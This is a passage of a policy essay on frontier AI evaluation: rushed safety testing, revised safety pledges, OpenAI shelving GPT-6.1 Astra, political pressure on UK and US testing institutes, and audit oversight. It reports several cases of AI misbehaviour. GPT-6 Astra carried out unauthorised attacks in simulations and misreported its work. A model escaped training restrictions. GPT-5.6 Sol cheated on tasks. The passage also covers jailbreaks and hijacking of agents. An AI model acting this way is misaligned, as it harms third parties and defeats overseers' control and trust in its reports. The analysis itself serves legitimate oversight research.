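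The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the sources' more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to retraining its models on specialised data to see whether they could help with tasks such as making biological weapons, but it reportedly did this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and then continued to develop them.

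OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with designing new ones or interpreting odd results.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also weaker than it looks. The blogger miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI began recruiting outside testers about seven months before it released GPT-4, but never said how long each of them had access. The six months may cover the whole testing campaign, whereas the "days" refer to how long some individual testers had access.

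Better evidence comes from evaluators and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. miclchen used an AI model to collect the following figures and spot-checked them:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
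| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table includes only cases in which somebody disclosed the testing time, so they may not be typical, and it doesn't show a steady decline. METR had longer with o3, the model in the Financial Times story, than with the two models before it. Even so, METR called that evaluation relatively short and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Every period in the table is shorter than 20 business days, which the EU's code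 of practice gives as an appropriate minimum for most systemic risks.

Some of this time is also less useful than it sounds. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. METR received its first version of the model on 4 November 2025 and learned on 11 November which version OpenAI regarded as final. The next day, it heard that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later, on 14 November.

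*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer periods let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun the tests. Larkfield's laboratory had 20 days for its 60 hacking exercises. If it spent eight days preparing and then ran five exercises a day, a ten-day limit would have left time for only ten exercises. If the model failed all ten, the laboratory could be 95% confident only that the true success rate was below 26%, compared with below 5% after 60 failures.

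Readers could at least see the weakness in that report. The laboratory might instead skip most of the preparation but still run all 60 exercises. The model would then fail some tasks it could have done with better tools, and the report would still give a limit of 5%.

Some developers have released models without publishing any safety test results at the time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it didn't consider the model to be frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. All three companies may have tested thoroughly in private, but people who used the models at release had no way to know.

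An outside evaluator can also get no chance to test a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models to test before launch. A later test can still find problems, but by then people are using the model.

### Promises that bend

A company that promises to slow down if its tests reveal a danger can later rewrite the promise. OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month as the Financial Times report. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

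Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge and replaced it with more flexible responses.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sets out the company's two main reasons. The first, as in the Larkfield example, is that if Anthropic slowed down and its competitors didn't, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The second is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

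In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and he treated the change as a question of trust. The policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic did not break its rules by changing them. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competition makes pausing hard, and Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise.

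Anthropic's first reason could still be right, because keeping the promise might leave the public worse off if a pause only let a more careless company take the lead. Outsiders can't check this because it depends on what competitors would have done. Any company in a race could also use the same argument to justify continuing.

The second reason describes a real problem, but it could be solved without removing the consequence. If someone outside Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, the company's reluctance to say so would matter much less.

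Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. METR has already reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One of METR's objections was that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The exchange probably improved the report, but by then Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covered, had been on sale for nearly 12 weeks.

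### Do evaluations lend legitimacy to decisions already made?

Apollo also looked at Opus 4.6 before its release. It received versions on 24 and 26 January, and decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model on 5 February. Anthropic had other evidence, and Apollo was right not to guess, but no rule required Anthropic to delay the release until Apollo could reach a conclusion.

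Critics of voluntary evaluation worry that companies will use it to make releases they have already decided on look responsible, a form of cosmetic compliance. The company hires a good laboratory and publishes the results, but none of this affects the release date. This can happen without cynicism, as when a safety team sincerely hopes that its findings will matter but the sales team has already promised the model to customers.

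The earlier example of opinion shopping shows how misleading a test can be when failing it rarely stops a release. In that example, half of all systems were sound, and an evaluator passed 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. If a failed test always stops a release, 10% of released systems are unsound. If only one failed test in five stops a release, 46% are unsound, compared with 50% with no testing. A customer who hears only that "independent experts tested the model" can't tell which case applies.

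METR repeated in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it was not providing formal oversight, but the warning is in a footnote, and most people who hear that METR tested the model will never see it.

Results that don't bind anyone can still be useful. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI found that the model completed unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes went ahead even after reasoning that an action was out of bounds. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the tests were run without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI released Astra anyway, but a bank that reads the result can refuse to let the model work unsupervised on its software.

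A published finding can also help someone who sues after an accident, because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Companies sometimes act on results voluntarily. eWeek reported that Anthropic changed its defences after outside testers tried to get round them in earlier evaluations.

Evaluations that have no formal power are therefore worth keeping, but these benefits depend on somebody reading the results and being able to act on them. Unlike a bank, the people whom a stolen model might harm can't protect themselves, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

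### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called this a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name.

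According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely and misreported what it had done. It had also become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against obedience. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work.

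So an internal test result can stop a release, but it is harder to tell why this one did. Recent incidents are the most obvious explanation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 September another model, which was supposed to be offline, bypassed its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, but it behaved similarly enough to make the test results look less hypothetical.

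Incidents had already persuaded OpenAI to slow down in August, when it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. But incidents can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after the attack on Hugging Face and despite the risky behaviour that UK AISI had found.

Publicity probably mattered too. Altman had just publicly supported a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. A launch followed by another breach would have been very embarrassing.

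OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and OpenAI might be liable for the damage. GPT-6 Astra was already available, so shelving an update cost less than shelving a new product would have. Evaluation results might have less influence on a release decision when the danger is to outsiders and the model would put the company ahead of its competitors.

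Finally, Jain's team may have had enough authority to insist on its standard. Her mention of a "bar" suggests that one existed, but it doesn't show who set it, whether OpenAI fixed it before seeing the results, or whether Altman could have overruled her. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations from a single decision, especially when most of what they know comes from the company. OpenAI could help by naming the two evaluations and publishing the scores it required.

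### Ways to make findings count

A minimum testing period of twenty business days is a sensible starting point because the EU's code and AEF-1 already use it. The period should start when the evaluator receives the final version and restart if the company changes that version significantly. Under that rule, METR's testing period for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have restarted when METR learned of the bug. Companies could shorten the delay by sharing early versions so that evaluators could prepare their tools in advance.

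Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up developers' staff time and can disrupt release schedules. Four weeks would be excessive for a minor update, so a lighter check could suffice, though companies would then be tempted to label major updates as minor. Company staff also need time to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how long the relevant teams had to consider results before release. Reporting this takes almost no effort and would reveal cases where teams had only a few hours.

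A minimum period before public release won't prevent harm from a model that a company already uses internally. For the most capable models, that period would have to start before wide internal use.

**Thresholds with stated consequences.** A company could commit before the test to delay the release if a score exceeds a certain value. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, but the rule needs to be very precise. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Whether the model exceeded a 40-hour threshold would therefore have depended on how METR scored the cheating.

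METR considered none of these numbers robust. A good rule would therefore also state what happens when a test is inconclusive. For severe risks, it seems reasonable to delay or restrict release until the company has better evidence, since otherwise it benefits from an unclear result. The policy in force when testing begins should also govern the decision, so that the company can't relax a threshold after its model has crossed it.

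A written response to each finding is much easier to require. The company would have to accept the finding and give a date for the fix, or reject it and give its reasons. US federal agencies have to tell Congress what they have done about recommendations from the Government Accountability Office. The office can't force them to comply, but it has usually found that they carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. That is encouraging, although Congress controls the agencies' budgets and auditors may avoid recommendations they expect an agency to reject. An AI company can more easily ignore the consequences of a bad reply, but journalists and courts would at least have something definite to check.

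When a company promises to fix a problem that an evaluation found, someone should later test whether the fix works. Rerunning the original test isn't enough, because the company may have trained the model to pass it. For example, if OpenAI tries to reduce deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, a better score on the same two evaluations could mean that the model is more honest or that it has learned to pass them. The evaluators should keep some new tasks secret for the second round.

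All these measures are weaker if the company can release the model whatever happens. Annual audits are of limited help because they will rarely coincide with a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that requires one. A regulator with the power to delay a release could act at the right time. Such a regulator would also weaken Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge, since competitors under the same regulator would have to wait too.

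The US government has already delayed a release without a formal licensing system. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6's capabilities before the June launch and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The company objected to making this process the default, saying it keeps the best tools from users and businesses.

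That objection has some merit, since a model that finds security flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and every month of delay does some harm. A regulator might also block a safe model out of excessive caution, or favour a well-connected company. Under the EU's narrower approach, the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but providers don't need its approval before each release.

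A possible compromise is to let the regulator hold a release for 30 days if an evaluator reports a serious unresolved finding. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, with any secrets removed. The hold would expire unless the regulator renewed it, and the company could appeal to a court. This would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its model for anyone to download, but it would cover most of the companies whose testing times appear in the table above.

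## Political pressure on government evaluators

A regulator with the power to delay a release may not use it well, because governments have their own interests in AI. Government evaluators get their money from taxpayers, so they avoid the problem of fees. But a minister decides what they study, their budget for next year and, usually, who leads them.

The head of a government institute who publishes an embarrassing report may lose her job, but she could probably earn more at an AI company, which weakens the threat. She may worry more about her staff's future projects, which the minister can end by cutting the institute's budget or changing its remit. She might soften one finding to protect the rest of the work, like an evaluator who tones down a report to keep access to a company.

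Governments also promote and buy AI. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) says that US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the 2023 number. Buying gives a government some bargaining power. Federal agencies have to keep the right to test the AI they buy for high-stakes work, whereas a law school described in the paper nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. But a department that has spent millions on a chatbot, and told voters how much money it will save, has little reason to want a test that shows the chatbot doesn't work.

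Government evaluators outside the EU also need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model in most cases, as METR and Apollo do. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given UK AISI internal policy guidance, prototypes of its safeguards, and models without guardrails. It shared these voluntarily. This year Anthropic released two models without letting UK AISI test them first.

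### New names and new priorities

In 2025 the two best-known government institutes and their international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names:

| Old name | New name | What changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February) | No focus on bias or freedom of speech; a new team on criminal misuse | Work on chemical, biological and cyber risks |
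| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June) | New duties to assess "adversary" systems and resist foreign regulation | Voluntary agreements with developers; national security tests |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December) | A narrower emphasis on measurement | The same ten members |

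The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the British change. It quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as promising that the institute's work "won't change", but ruled out a focus on bias. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He added that his department would handle bias through its AI assurance work and a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

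The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was "deeply concerned" and thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. He and Kyle could both be right. If the government's institute had done little work on bias, its daily work would hardly change, but the public could no longer expect it to do more.

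Birtwistle's worry looks stronger now, because Kyle's department no longer exists. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced in July 2026 that a new prime minister had split up the department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The announcement doesn't mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. Another team may have taken them over, but a promise that somebody else will test for a harm is easy to lose in a reorganisation. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake that will lose time and expertise.

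The Cabinet Office is also responsible for getting civil servants to use AI. The institute may benefit from being closer to the prime minister, but it now works alongside officials whose targets could be harder to meet after a bad test result. A hint of this conflict came in February 2025, when the government used the same announcement to publicise an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised a different concern, that the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory signalled wider military use of AI systems with serious security flaws.

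The American change came on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. The same small office therefore had to evaluate American products and promote them abroad.

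MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission, while Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The emphasis on security dates back to at least November 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce under President Biden set up a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. The duty to promote American technology seems the more important change, since it gave CAISI a reason to prefer some results to others.

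The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave a blander explanation for its new name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name reflected the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Ten governments can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on whether it is safe, but focusing on measurement narrows the network's work. Its first guide leaves out red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, though the network may cover them later.

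### The study that NIST didn't publish

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to break several AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the US institute, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The researchers tested Meta's Llama model, a platform for building AI models, a generator of video avatars and a security product, with representatives of the companies present. They used NIST's risk framework to look for problems such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots.

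They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. They also found some categories in NIST's framework too vague to be useful. The team finished its report, but NIST never published it. Wired revealed this in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarised Wired's account.

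Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A participant suspected resistance to topics related to diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

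In *unofficial publication* (2025), a short signed post on a Williams College website, one participant confirmed that the report existed and had never appeared. The participant pointed out that it was January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Nobody has published an order to withhold the report or established who made the decision and when. Biden was president until 20 January, so if the main account is right, his officials may have withheld the report before anyone in the new administration asked them to. The reason could also be more mundane, since the report criticised NIST's own framework.

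The count of 139 is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were. But the companies had staff present and could start on repairs, while customers in India had no warning that a request in Gujarati might get past Llama's safeguards. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan called for this kind of red-teaming, so someone may have paid to repeat work that NIST already had but hadn't published.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

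Politics can also affect which results a government publicises. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models on its own computers and compared them with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks.

The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

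There are good reasons to suspect that policy shaped this evaluation. CAISI's founding statement had already called foreign systems "adversary" AI, and the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI did not report how often any of the models repeated misleading US government claims, so a model would not have been marked down for repeating them.

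The comparison of safeguards is also partly a comparison of open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the developer's filters, whereas people use most of the American models through a company that can add its own. This creates a real difference in risk, but not one that is purely between the two countries' models. CAISI did include one open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which makes the comparison fairer.

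CAISI's defenders have a reasonable case. American firms were adopting DeepSeek's models quickly and needed to know about their weaknesses. The evaluation reported results for both countries' models, and METR, which doesn't answer to the Commerce Department, also judged in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were some months behind the American frontier. The measurements may well be sound, but METR's result supports only the capability claim, not the findings about security or propaganda.

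CAISI also found faults in American products, but the public heard about them differently. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 testers were able to take over another user's ChatGPT agent with a 50% success rate. OpenAI fixed the problem, and both OpenAI and CAISI described the episode as successful cooperation. It makes sense to let a company repair a dangerous fault before anyone announces it. But a hijacked agent can do similar damage wherever its model comes from, and a reader who saw both announcements would think of the American flaw as a success for testing and the Chinese flaws as a reason not to buy.

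Kyle's instructions to the British institute were more even-handed, at least as written. He wrote that "a security risk is a security risk" and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

### CAISI in 2026

This year the pressure on CAISI became much more direct. In April the White House abruptly asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

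On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing models with advanced hacking abilities. It asks developers to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) explains that several agencies will build a secret benchmark and that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, will decide which models cross its threshold. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

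Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times article, which relies on unnamed sources, adds that CAISI continued its evaluations internally. By November it still wasn't publishing and had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported in October that three senior officials would move there.

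CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 25 researchers and leave nothing for computing. A developer could spend more than CAISSI's annual budget training one model, so CAISSI has to rely heavily on companies for help.

The administration has some arguments in its favour. Publishing a hacking benchmark would help attackers, and it could also help developers train their models to pass. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and others told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. But these arguments don't explain why the public can't have a short summary of a result. They also don't explain a refusal that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release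 Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. The administration declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement it had reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

AI companies sometimes favor a stronger government evaluator. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A capable public tester can reassure customers, and companies may prefer dealing with scientists to dealing with an intelligence agency that decides in secret.

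### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board should oversee the findings and the company's response.

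Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the same firm to design its controls and judge them. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and would profit from the accreditation she recommends, but she is right about the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter could have filled part of that gap.

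Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, so courts have no statute to apply and companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord. The administration also hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might have some power over a signatory that advertised an outside audit and never had one. But because "auditor" is undefined, a company could hire almost anyone and truthfully claim to have kept its promise. The commission's chairman also belongs to the new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, whose job is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

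### What elected governments should decide

One reply to complaints about political pressure is that elected governments are supposed to set priorities. Whether to spend public money testing for biological weapons risks or for bias in hiring software is a political choice. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly, but not an institute's scientists, who come from a small field and may have unusual worries. A fully independent institute could spend years on the risk that most interests its staff and ignore the risks that worry everyone else.

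This is a good defence of what Kyle did in 2025. He announced the new remit publicly, named the subjects he was dropping and explained himself to Parliament. People who think he chose the wrong harms have a political disagreement with him.

A minister's electoral mandate doesn't justify hiding an evaluation's results, because voters need those results to judge her. It is also a weak justification for instructions that the public learns about only from anonymous sources, as happened when CAISI stopped publishing.

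Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility must base its economic forecasts on the government's actual policies and may not examine alternatives, but it decides what to say about the effects of those policies. An AI institute could likewise take its priorities from a minister while keeping control of its methods, conclusions and publications.

A minister could still get round this by dropping a subject from the remit just before an awkward result is published. The law could deal with that by applying a new remit only to new projects, so that evaluators finish and publish the work they have already begun.

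### Safeguards for public evaluators

No dedicated law established either the British or the American institute, which is why ministers can rename or move them so easily. A statute could forbid ministers to direct individual tests and require them to publish any change of remit. Parliament or Congress could still change the law, but only after a public debate and a vote.

Fixed terms do little to protect agency heads unless the law also limits dismissal. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak employment figures, although she had a four-year term. The US Supreme Court has made limits on dismissal harder to impose for heads of agencies with significant executive power. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it belongs to Congress. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. An evaluator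 there would still need companies or a new law to give it access to unreleased models.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of the Office for Budget Responsibility's leaders. Extending this rule to the AI Security Institute's leaders would cost almost nothing.

A legal duty to publish would address the failures at NIST and CAISI most directly. The law could give an institute 90 days after a test to publish the model's name, the question tested and the main conclusion, with dangerous details in a secret annex for a legislative committee. If the institute needed longer, it would have to give its reasons. Officials could still avoid writing an awkward report, so the institute should also register its tests before running them.

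Funding an institute for five years at a time would make it harder for a minister to punish it for one report, and would let it hire people who could earn far more elsewhere. But a failing institute would also keep its funding for five years. A review by outside scientists halfway through could identify the failure without giving the minister control.

Legislators can ask questions without any new law, but their questions may not achieve much. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, and in November it still wasn't publishing. Legislators have more influence when they control an institute's funding or can call its scientists to testify without a minister's permission. Some will also use hearings to attack findings that hurt a company in their district.

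Parallel tests by several countries protect against pressure from any one government. If three institutes test the same model and each has a hypothetical 30% chance of burying a bad result, the chance that all three bury it is 0.3³, or about 3%, if their decisions are independent. If the decisions all depend on the same threat from Washington, so that either all three institutes bury the result or none do, the chance stays at 30%.

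The international network could organise such tests, and some members already favour openness. The Canadian institute has argued for maximum transparency except where details would help someone misuse a model or spoil a future test, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But parallel testing works best for models that anyone can download. Singapore or Kenya could repeat CAISI's tests of DeepSeek to check whether CAISI exaggerated. They would need an American company's permission to check whether the US government has been too lenient with that company's unreleased model.

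## Who checks the evaluators

Governments can supervise private evaluators as well as test models themselves. Supervision matters more once a law makes audits compulsory, because a company that only wants to satisfy the law has a reason to look for the cheapest or most lenient auditor.

Suppose a thorough audit of an AI developer costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $500,000, and both end in a polished report that finds no serious problems. The developer's customers can't tell which kind they are reading, so the thorough report reassures them no more than the superficial one, and the developer gets little for the extra $1.5 million. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which bad cars drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. The problem is worse for audits, because a company may prefer a lenient audit, whereas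 people buying a used car want a good one. Experience won't correct this quickly, since a lenient auditor looks as good as a strict one as long as its clients are lucky.

### What supervision makes costly

In the earlier model of candour, supervision works mostly by raising the chance that someone exposes a false pass (q) and the evaluator's loss if that happens (L).

Accreditation means that an authority checks auditors' competence before they may work. This makes it harder to enter the market without qualified staff and gives auditors a licence that can be taken away. But an accreditor looks at an auditor's people and procedures, and a well-qualified firm can still be lenient, as Gujarat's certified auditors were. AI accreditors would also have few settled methods to check auditors against. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026),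 Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy call it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

Careless or lenient audits are riskier for a firm if an inspector may later read the files. Suppose a firm does 20 audits a year, four of them too lenient, and an inspector picks five at random. The inspector has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four, but only a 25% chance of finding the lenient audit if there is just one. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a firm that is often too lenient than one that is too lenient once. There may be few enough frontier AI audits for an inspector to read every file.

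When a supervisor finds misconduct, it can fine the firm, stop it from taking new clients or ban an individual from the profession. Bans on individuals are useful because a partner who wants to keep a client may lose little if the firm pays a fine.

Liability lets people who relied on a bad audit sue the auditor. It needs no inspectors, and victims have a strong reason to look for evidence. But a court usually hears the case only after the harm, and a small non-profit auditor could never pay for a catastrophe. Courts have also worried about auditors owing money to an unlimited number of strangers. For that reason, New York's highest court refused in 1931 to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, though the lender could still sue for fraud. An AI auditor facing unlimited claims might stop doing audits, or fill its reports with so many caveats that nobody could rely on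 them. A cap on damages for honest mistakes, with no cap for fraud, would avoid the worst of these effects.

### Enron and the American audit regulator

Before 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which Andersen made public about a month after its client Enron went bankrupt.

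In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had almost disappeared.

Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards for their audits, inspects their work and can punish them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so an auditor can't threaten to stop paying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board and approves its budget.

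The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It has to publish a report each time, but criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls stay secret at first. The PCAOB may publish these only if the firm doesn't deal with them satisfactorily within 12 months, as its report on KPMG explains (PCAOB, 2026). Firms therefore have a reason to fix problems quickly. In March, the PCAOB (2026) did release further parts of an earlier report because a firm had missed its deadline.

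#### What happened to audit quality

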